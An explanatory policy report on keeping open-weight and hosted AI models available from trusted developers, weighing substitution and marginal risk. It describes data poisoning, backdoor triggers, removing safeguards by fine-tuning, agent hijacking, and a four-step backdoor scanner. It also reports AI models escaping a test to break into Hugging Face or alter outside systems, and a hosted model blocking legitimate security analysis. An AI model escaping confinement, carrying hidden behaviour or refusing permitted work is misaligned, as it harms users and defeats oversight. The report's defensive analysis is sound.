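# Policy for keeping open-weight and hosted AI models available from trusted developers

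## Open-weight models, hosted models and what makes a developer trusted

Companies that build large AI models supply them to the public in two ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let people send it requests. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Much of the policy debate concerns whether governments should restrict the second practice, because criminals and hostile states can download the model too. One argument against restriction is that people who cannot get a capable model from a trusted developer may use one from an untrusted developer, and some of those models could contain hidden behaviour or malware. On this view, a government protects its citizens partly by keeping good models available to them.

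A person who downloads an open-weight model gets mostly a file of *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights and some widely available software are enough to run the model, without the developer's permission or cooperation. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs new models on his blog, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

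An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. A *hosted model* is one that people use over a network while the weights stay on the servers of the company that runs it, called the *host*. A model can be both, as K3 is. A *model hub*, such as the site Hugging Face, stores and distributes model files.

### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call any downloadable model "open-source", as the Beijing city government did in its notice about K3, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot itself, as Willison observed, keeps to the accurate term, "open weight". Open-source software normally comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, under a licence with few conditions.

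K3 meets neither condition. Moonshot has not published its complete training data or every part of the training process, as Digital Trends reported in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the weights, but it sets extra conditions for big companies. A firm that offers models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. Very large products must also show users the name "Kimi K3".

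The missing training data matters more than the licence for anyone worried about hidden behaviour. An outsider with the weights can test the model on as many inputs as they like, but cannot look up what the developer trained it on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly.

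### Three routes to the user

K3 first reached users through Moonshot's own service, then through other companies' hosts and as a download. Each route puts different people in control.

| | Moonshot's own service | Another company's host | Download to the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use | Moonshot | The host | Only the user |
| Who can refuse requests | Moonshot | The host | Nobody, once the user has removed the refusals that training put into the weights |
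| Who can correct a fault | Moonshot, for all its customers at once | The host, for its own customers | The user, who may ignore the developer's fix |
| Who can withdraw the model | Moonshot | The host, from its own service only | Nobody; a hub can delete only the copy it stores |

From 16 to 27 July 2026, the public could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a provider that offers a model this way can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and block an account at any time. The drawbacks for customers are that their sensitive data goes to the provider and the model can change without notice.

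On the day the weights were released, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot. NVIDIA (2026), the American chip company, offers K3 under its own trial terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. When another company hosts K3, customers' requests go to that company's servers rather than Moonshot's. Customers then have less reason to worry about a Chinese company reading their prompts, but the weights are the same, so anything hidden in them is still there.

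It can be hard to tell who is hosting a model. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI systems on computational biology, accessed Z.AI's GLM 5.2 through OpenRouter, and five companies supplied the answers: Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Together and Chutes. Requests for one model can therefore fall under five sets of rules about logging and filtering. Moonshot has some control over the larger hosts through the separate agreement in its licence, but it has no technical means of switching off a copy that a host already runs.

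Even that hold is mostly gone once a user downloads the model. The user gets privacy and a version that stays the same until they change it, which Solaiman and colleagues count among the main benefits of running a model locally. But nobody else can step in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, hubs can put a real obstacle in front of casual wrongdoers by taking a model down, but motivated people will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

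K3's size limits who can run it in a way that law cannot. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run. Solaiman and colleagues priced one common accelerator at about $25,000 in early 2025, so 64 would cost $1.6 million before servers and electricity. Few individuals will spend that much, though they can run a small open-weight model on a personal computer. A government that wants some influence over the largest models will find it much easier to regulate hosts than to control downloads.

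### Safeguards and fine-tuning

*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by Casper and colleagues, lists those usually used by companies that keep their weights private: training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and enforcement of usage rules. Only the training is built into the weights. A host can add its own screening programs to a downloaded model, but a user who runs the model alone can leave them out, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial.

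The trained refusals are weaker than they look because *fine-tuning*, further training that changes how an existing model behaves, can erode them. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes in its house style, or a university might adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Somebody else can train the model on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers, which weakens its refusals. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of such examples can be enough, and that fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes erodes refusals unintentionally. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on hosted models, but they still see the requests and can close the account.

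Fine-tuning can also add behaviour. An attacker could train a *backdoor* into a respected open-weight model, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The attacker could then upload the copy under a name that makes it look like an ordinary improved version. The copy might pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

### What "trusted" can mean

A *trusted developer*, in the full sense, is one whose identity, conduct and model files outsiders can check, and whom somebody can hold to account. Policy debates often use a narrower test, of which there are at least three.

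The simplest basis for trust is the developer's country. Officials can apply it quickly, and it indicates which government could pressure the developer and which courts could reach it, but it provides no information about any particular model. The developer's record of testing models before release, admitting faults and repairing them is more informative. However, someone has to collect and judge that record, and a new company has hardly any. Users can also confirm that a file is the one its named developer published by comparing a digital fingerprint of the download with the developer's own. This takes little effort and almost no judgment. It catches impostors and files altered on the way, but not a backdoor that the developer added before publication.

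In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. As Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts, the company first asked a hosted American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure.

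A test based on the developer's country would have ruled out GLM 5.2, the model that worked. Z.AI's record is mixed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused the company of *distillation*, or training on another model's outputs, without permission. But according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company let vetted security partners evaluate its later model, GLM-5.3, before it published the weights. Hugging Face also had the GLM 5.2 weights on its own machines, where it could check the file and keep the intrusion data to itself. None of this, including the successful job and an authentic file, proves that GLM 5.2 is free of hidden behaviour.

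### Three dangers

Here, a *malicious model* is a model, or the file that carries it, that somebody made or altered to act against its user. The term covers two dangers, and people often confuse both with *misuse*, in which the user is the attacker and somebody else is the victim.

One danger lies in the model's behaviour. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write secure programs for everyone except the customers of one bank. A backdoor is intentional, unlike an ordinary fault. Moonshot warns that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are ambiguous, which could seriously harm a user, but a developer that publishes such a warning is describing a defect. A related problem is *agent hijacking*, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account) reads a web page where a stranger has hidden instructions,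 and follows them. The stranger is the hostile party in this case, but a model that is easy to hijack exposes its user to much the same harm as a malicious one, so a careful buyer would want to know about both.

A model download can also contain malware in files other than the weights. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within days somebody had copied its description almost word for word into a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May, by which time it was among the most popular pages on the site. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a script in the repository that fetched a program to steal data from Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository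 Typosquats OpenAI* reports more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but the researchers thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated that figure, so the number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository.

OpenAI's country and record did not protect people who downloaded the fake, but checking the publisher's account name would have. Running code that comes with a model is also hard to avoid. On the genuine K3 page, the instructions for one popular software library include turning on "trust_remote_code", which lets program files from the repository run on the user's machine.

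A model doesn't have to be malicious to be misused. A fraudster can write phishing messages with a sound model from a reputable developer, whether hosted or downloaded. A policy can reduce the risk from malicious models while raising the risk of misuse. For example, wider access to trustworthy open weights might draw people away from malicious models but also give fraudsters a better tool.

### Kimi K3 and the policy question

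When 2026 began, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then leading American models, but claimed better results than the other models it had tested. Just Security described K3 as "dramatically" cheaper than its American rivals, while The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes it as slightly cheaper and mentions a British test that found its hacking skills far behind. After Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, an American company could run a Chinese model that was nearly as good as the best in its own data centre, and neither Moonshot nor the American or Chinese government could withdraw it.

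US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Moonshot denied it and credited changes to the model's architecture. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought the timing made Fable 5 an unlikely source. Officials also suggested restricting Chinese models, while an industry letter urged them not to restrict open weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, there was no blanket ban and the government had not put the developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In early November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released its next set of weights on Hugging Face.

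The restriction that did arrive, on 19 November, concerns computing power. Certain data centres outside the United States now need permission to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an estimate by a person familiar with Moonshot's operations that the company's next flagship could be delayed until mid-2027. The rule may slow future models, but it does not address K3.

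Governments have other tools. *Staged release* widens access to a model in steps, with checks between them. A *model licence* sets the developer's legal terms. A *government permit* is state permission that a developer needs before it releases, exports or sells a model. A *provider standard* is a requirement, voluntary or legal, that developers, hosts or hubs must meet. A state can also pay for good models and guarantee access to them. How well any of these tools works depends heavily on *substitution* and *marginal risk*. Substitution is whether people change models when availability, price or restrictions change. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

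The policy question is whether governments should keep capable models from trusted developers available, both as downloadable weights and as hosted services, and whether doing so would reduce people's exposure to malicious models.

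## The arguments for and against keeping open weights available

The *substitution argument*, that keeping good models available protects people from bad ones, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will use some AI model, whatever governments do.
2. Without good models from trusted developers, more people will choose unverified ones, meaning models whose developer or files nobody has checked.
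3. Unverified models are likelier than trusted ones to be malicious.
4. Keeping trusted models available therefore lowers the harm that malicious models do.

### What would refute the argument

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that if the United States abandons open-weight models, China may spread more dangerous ones to every country, where malicious people can download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that restrictions without other forms of governance move demand towards models that are harder to see and control. Its evidence includes the spread of quantised models (compressed copies that run on cheaper machines) and users switching to APIs in other countries.

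Both works are about where people go, but neither shows that the models they end up with attack their users. Hedlin mainly worries about misuse, and a model that regulators can't see may still be harmless to the person running it.

The first premise would be false if most people stopped using AI when a service closed, or went back to search engines and ordinary software. Comparing total AI use before and after a shutdown would show whether this happens. The premise probably holds for a programmer who works with a model all day, but is less likely to hold for somebody who has tried one twice.

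The premise that people will turn to unverified models is easier to doubt, because someone who loses one trusted model can usually find another. Usage data showing that nearly everyone moved to a different trusted model after a withdrawal would refute it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks that outlawing a dangerous model would make it as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. But an unverified model is usually legal and can sit on the same hub as other models, as the fake Privacy Filter did.

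Researchers could test the third premise by searching a sample of trusted models and a sample of unverified ones for malware and backdoors, then comparing the rates. Equal rates would refute the premise, although the count would miss backdoors in either group that no test triggers. The fake Privacy Filter also raises the possibility that popular releases from trusted developers help attackers by giving them respected names to imitate.

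Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on two more assumptions. One is that a trusted model draws people away from unverified ones, which it won't do if it is too expensive or too weak. The other is that releasing it does not cause more harm through misuse than it prevents.

### Whether hosted models could do the job alone

If a trusted hosted service could attract the same users, a government could have the protection without the risks of publishing weights. Hedlin thinks closed models cannot compete on their own. Open-weight models are often cheaper, and businesses and researchers want to adapt a model and keep their data on systems they control. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone must respond without waiting for a distant server and keep working when the connection drops.

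A hosted model can also become unavailable for political reasons. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Shepard and Eastland report for Bloomberg that the brief export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable both products. A foreign company running downloaded weights would have kept its access.

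A free hosted service from a trusted developer would probably be enough for a student who wants help with an essay, and the host could still block abuse. It would not be enough for a hospital that may not send patient records outside its own network. Hosted models were also not enough for Hugging Face when the safeguards on hosted Claude models blocked much of its analysis of the July intrusion. Hosted models alone could therefore meet some of the demand for unverified models, but how much depends on why people chose those models.

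### A worked example

The substitution argument can be written as a comparison between two yearly amounts of harm:

Avoided harm = N × Δs × (p_u − p_t) × L_c

Added misuse harm = m × L_m

N is the number of users, and Δs is the share of them who leave unverified models because a trusted one is available. The yearly chance of compromise is p_u for someone using an unverified model and p_t for someone using a trusted one. L_c is the average loss from one compromise. The release makes possible m extra misuse incidents a year, with an average loss of L_m each.

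The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a quarter of 1,000,000 users stop using unverified models, so Δs is 0.25. Their yearly chance of compromise falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, a difference of 0.00045. Across those 250,000 people, that means 112.5 fewer compromises each year.

Now suppose a misuse incident costs 100 times as much as a compromise. The release breaks even at 1.125 added incidents a year, since 112.5 divided by 100 is 1.125. Any more than that and it does net harm. The result moves a long way when one input changes:

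| Change to the invented numbers | Compromises avoided per year | Added misuse incidents per year at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112.5 | 1.125 |
| Only 2% of users switch (Δs = 0.02) | 9 | 0.09 |
| Unverified models are safer (p_u = 1/10,000) | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| A misuse incident costs 10,000 times as much as a compromise | 112.5 | 0.01125 |

With only 2% switching away from unverified models, one extra misuse incident every eleven years would cancel the gain. If misuse could cause harm on the scale of an epidemic, even a tiny added chance of that harm might outweigh the benefit of a large switch.

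The same calculation helps with the question about hosted models. If a trusted hosted service would persuade 15% of users to switch, and publishing the weights as well would raise this to 25%, the hosted service alone avoids 67.5 compromises and publishing the weights avoids another 45. Publishing the weights therefore breaks even at 0.45 added incidents a year rather than 1.125.

The formula leaves out the models' ordinary usefulness, which is why most people use them. It also assumes that everyone was already using a model. If a trusted release attracts 100,000 people who had never used one, and their risk is also 1 in 20,000, about five of them each year will suffer a compromise they would otherwise have avoided.

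### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights have reasons beyond substitution, including scrutiny. Outsiders who have the weights can check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work internally isn't possible through an API. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, says that most useful testing requires access to the weights, but that the most exhaustive testing requires more.

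A sceptic can answer that examiners don't need the weights to be public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urges developers to look for less risky ways of getting the benefits of openness, and giving vetted researchers access is an obvious candidate. But a developer may then end up choosing its own examiners, while public release also lets in those it would rather keep out.

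Running a model locally gives users privacy that is harder to provide by other means. But a fraudster gets the same privacy as a law firm protecting its clients' papers, and once both can download the weights, nobody can deny it to the fraudster alone.

Open weights can also help defenders. A security team may need a model that can work through an attack without refusing. NTIA gives the example of Security-BERT, a fine-tuned open model that detects cyber threats while keeping sensitive data away from outside companies. But attackers can use the same abilities, and the balance between attack and defence may differ between fields. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after finding it, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. NTIA also observes that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. A host could help outside defenders by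 giving vetted teams a model with fewer refusals, though those teams would then depend on the host's approval in an emergency.

Open weights also increase competition. A small company can build on a published model instead of paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train one, and several hosts can sell the same model and undercut each other. The best reply is that most of this benefit doesn't require publishing the most dangerous models, since a cheap open-weight model some way behind the leading ones can still summarise documents and write routine code. It is also unclear who will fund open-weight models. Hedlin reports that open-weight companies have struggled to raise money because they give their main product away.

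### The case against

The most basic objection is that nobody can undo a release. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can always open a closed model later. Waiting six months delays users' access by six months, while releasing a dangerous model too early may do much more harm, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Supporters of release can point out that this permanence also protects users from a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. They can add that closed weights may not stay secret, because thieves can steal them, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

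Removable safeguards make the problem worse. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the refusals from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everybody else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

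One promising safeguard is to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training text. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. But Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

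The remaining objection is that developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models. They can't see patterns of abuse or trace an incident to an account, and they can't rely on labels that mark text and images as AI-made, because users can remove them. This matters less for the very largest models, which most customers will use through a host. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can also study abuse of similar hosted models for hints about what people are doing with the downloaded ones, but admit that this doesn't fully make up for the lack of monitoring.

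They conclude that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. This is a concession, since Z.AI itself publishes weights. They also suggest that this threshold could rise if the wider community gets better at finding and countering threats.

### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

Much of this disagreement is about marginal risk, so it depends on what people compare a new model with. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or last year's model, withholding the new model achieves little.

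*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. Look at the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
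6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Criminals sent targeted phishing emails long before they had language models, and a filter can catch a suspicious message whether a person or a model wrote it, so the added risk may be small. Fine-tuning an image model to make sexual pictures of a particular person without their consent is different, because it gives the abuser a new ability that the old defences don't stop. The procedure also covers comparisons with a hosted release, and an assessor should check that release's defences rather than assume they work.

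In the worked example, m is a number of incidents rather than a percentage increase, because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose ten companies each release a model that makes three additional serious incidents possible every year. Each company can truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than what was already available. After the tenth release, 30 more serious incidents are possible each year than at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total rises undetected.

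This happens because the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparing a model with the world before modern AI from comparing it with the riskiest models already available. AI developers often don't specify which baseline they are using. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release only against the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

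Competition adds to the problem. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their precautions once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If every company reasons this way, each can become reckless because it expects the others to be. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, compares such a company to a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and few people would excuse that laboratory because others were doing similar work.

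The worked example has the same weakness. If the first trusted release avoids 112.5 compromises and adds one misuse incident as harmful as 100 compromises, its benefit slightly exceeds its harm. If a better model follows and adds another such incident, its benefit comes only from new switchers, because the 250,000 people who have already left unverified models can't leave them again. If the new switchers are another 2% of users, the second release avoids nine compromises but does as much harm as 100.

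A supporter of the second release could fairly reply that unverified models improve too, and that without a new trusted model some of those 250,000 people might go back to them. In that case, the release should get credit for keeping them. Usage data on how quickly people switch when a better model appears is therefore very important.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single company that cannot stop others from releasing models. If an equally capable model is already on every hub, one company's restraint protects almost nobody. But a government can set rules for many developers at once, so it can reasonably ask for a second comparison, against the level of risk at a fixed date such as 2023, and decide how much total risk it will accept. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

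### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a lobbying contest after Kimi K3 appeared. A group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within a day. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights") later reported more than 270 signatories.

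The signatories argue that open weights widen access, encourage competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, give startups and researchers more computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying.

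The letter's signatories warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, but they don't make the substitution argument that Americans would end up with malicious models. The letter is evidence of what a large part of the industry wants, but it contains no data on people's exposure.

Most of the signatories stand to gain from what they are asking for. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* explains that Nvidia benefits when many small companies need chips, and that Meta can give models away without hurting its advertising business. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius and Together, which also signed, earn money by hosting other developers' weights. OpenAI's position is less straightforward because its main products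 are closed and, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder, it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. In a reply posted on the company's website on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

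Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with aims of their own, and he thinks open weights may increase these risks. But he sees no use in banning American businesses from running open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

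That point counts against a ban meant to prevent misuse, but it does not settle whether to ban malicious models, which harm their own users. A backdoor could hurt a legitimate business that used the model, and a rule against unverified models could protect that business if it had a good alternative.

Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban. He accepts much of what the signatories say about access and competition, but disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years. The signatories were a little more careful than he suggests,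 writing that openness "may be" an important path to safety. But they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, and they gave no evidence about biology.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open-weight rivals threaten its prices. Shepard and Eastland report that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was among those who accused the company of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, an accusation Amodei denied. Hindustan Times argues that Amodei's preferred measures favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. Nvidia, which sells chips, also has a commercial interest in the debate. These interests don't disprove Amodei's argument about biology or the case for competition.

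### MacCarthy's case for testing

Amodei and MacCarthy agree that the government should test capable open models. MacCarthy is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University with no evident commercial stake in the outcome. He wrote on 13 August, after the US government had apparently left open-weight models out of its new voluntary safety reviews. He thinks banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but he also thinks the industry campaign went too far by winning them an exemption from checks that closed models faced.

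MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make little sense to test the new version less thoroughly because more people will be able to run it.

A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the host of a closed model can inspect the fine-tuning data and close the account. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model will do without them. Tse and colleagues consider such a test necessary before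 a developer publishes the weights of any capable model.

MacCarthy does want bans on individual models that fail. He rejects the claim that such bans would be unenforceable, because most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. Determined criminals would still find copies, but he compares the bans to gun laws, which he credits with greatly improving public safety even though some people break them. He considers foreign hosts a bigger gap, which he would try to close by cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

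His proposal is compatible with the substitution argument as long as enough good models pass the tests, because ordinary users could then move from a banned model to a tested one. If the tests were so slow or expensive that only a few large companies could get through them, the policy might leave people with the shortage of trusted models described in the substitution argument.

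## Tests for hidden or untrustworthy behaviour in released models

The substitution argument assumes that unverified models attack their users more often than trusted ones do, and MacCarthy's proposal assumes that testers can identify the dangerous models. A buyer can fairly easily test whether a model gives politically slanted answers or follows instructions hidden in an email. Finding a backdoor is much harder, because the buyer doesn't know the trigger.

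### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model learns a backdoor from training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour an attacker wants. Planting such examples is called *data poisoning*. The attacker doesn't have to work for the developer, because developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish poisoned pages and hope a developer collects them.

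In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training text to poison it. If that were true, poisoning a large model would take an impractical number of documents. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text, designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. They trained 72 models, counting repeats.

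The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An earlier experiment had let the attacker control 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length for a model of that size.

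Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well the backdoor worked. The same happened with OpenAI's hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model on examples from an outside contractor could therefore accidentally poison its own version.

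None of this shows that a stranger could backdoor a model on sale today. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that weakens the code written for one bank might take many more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave another model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Kimi K3 also has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

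The study limits what a buyer can infer from a developer's good reputation, because an honest developer could publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

### Searching for a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can survive standard safety training. Other researchers have since looked for ways to detect them, such as monitoring a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes predicted very accurately when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. However, the same signal might be missing in another family of models, or in a model that an attacker had trained to fool a known probe.

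A probe monitors a model already in use. It may give a warning in time to block a bad answer, but it can't show a buyer beforehand whether the model has a problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper by researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, tested models with 1 and 8 billion weights using triggers the researchers already knew. It reports that internal signals separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly.

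Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft for inspecting models before use. It requires the weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that somebody used to poison them.
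2. Find the strings of text that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. Put each string in front of some ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. A trigger makes the model process the string almost separately from the question. The output also becomes more predictable and moves away from the normal answer.
4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

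The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger, because part is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token (a word or part of a word) set it off about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The backdoored models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with a fixed reply and five of the six that responded with insecure code, and it raised no false alarms. Two earlier detectors did worse in this experiment than their inventors had reported, which is a reason to be careful with any detector that only its inventors have tested.

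The scanner also had an advantage at the last step, because the researchers chose measures of changed behaviour that suited the backdoors they had planted, one for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A buyer wouldn't know which measure to use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be only one of several defences.

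Even a scanner with a good detection rate can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. As an invented example, suppose a hub holds a million models, 100 of which have backdoors like those in the experiment. A scanner that catches 88% would find 88. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models, which a test on 13 clean models can't rule out, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The hub's staff could check these alarms, since the scanner gives them a string to try. For a buyer, a clean scan would cut the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000, but only if the attacker had used a kind of backdoor that the scanner can find.

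Triggers that aren't fixed strings are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This wasn't a full trial of the scanner, because it used a single setting and short outputs and left out the later steps. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are circumstances, such as the year being 2028. They already knew what the backdoor would make the model do. Their methods could identify the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

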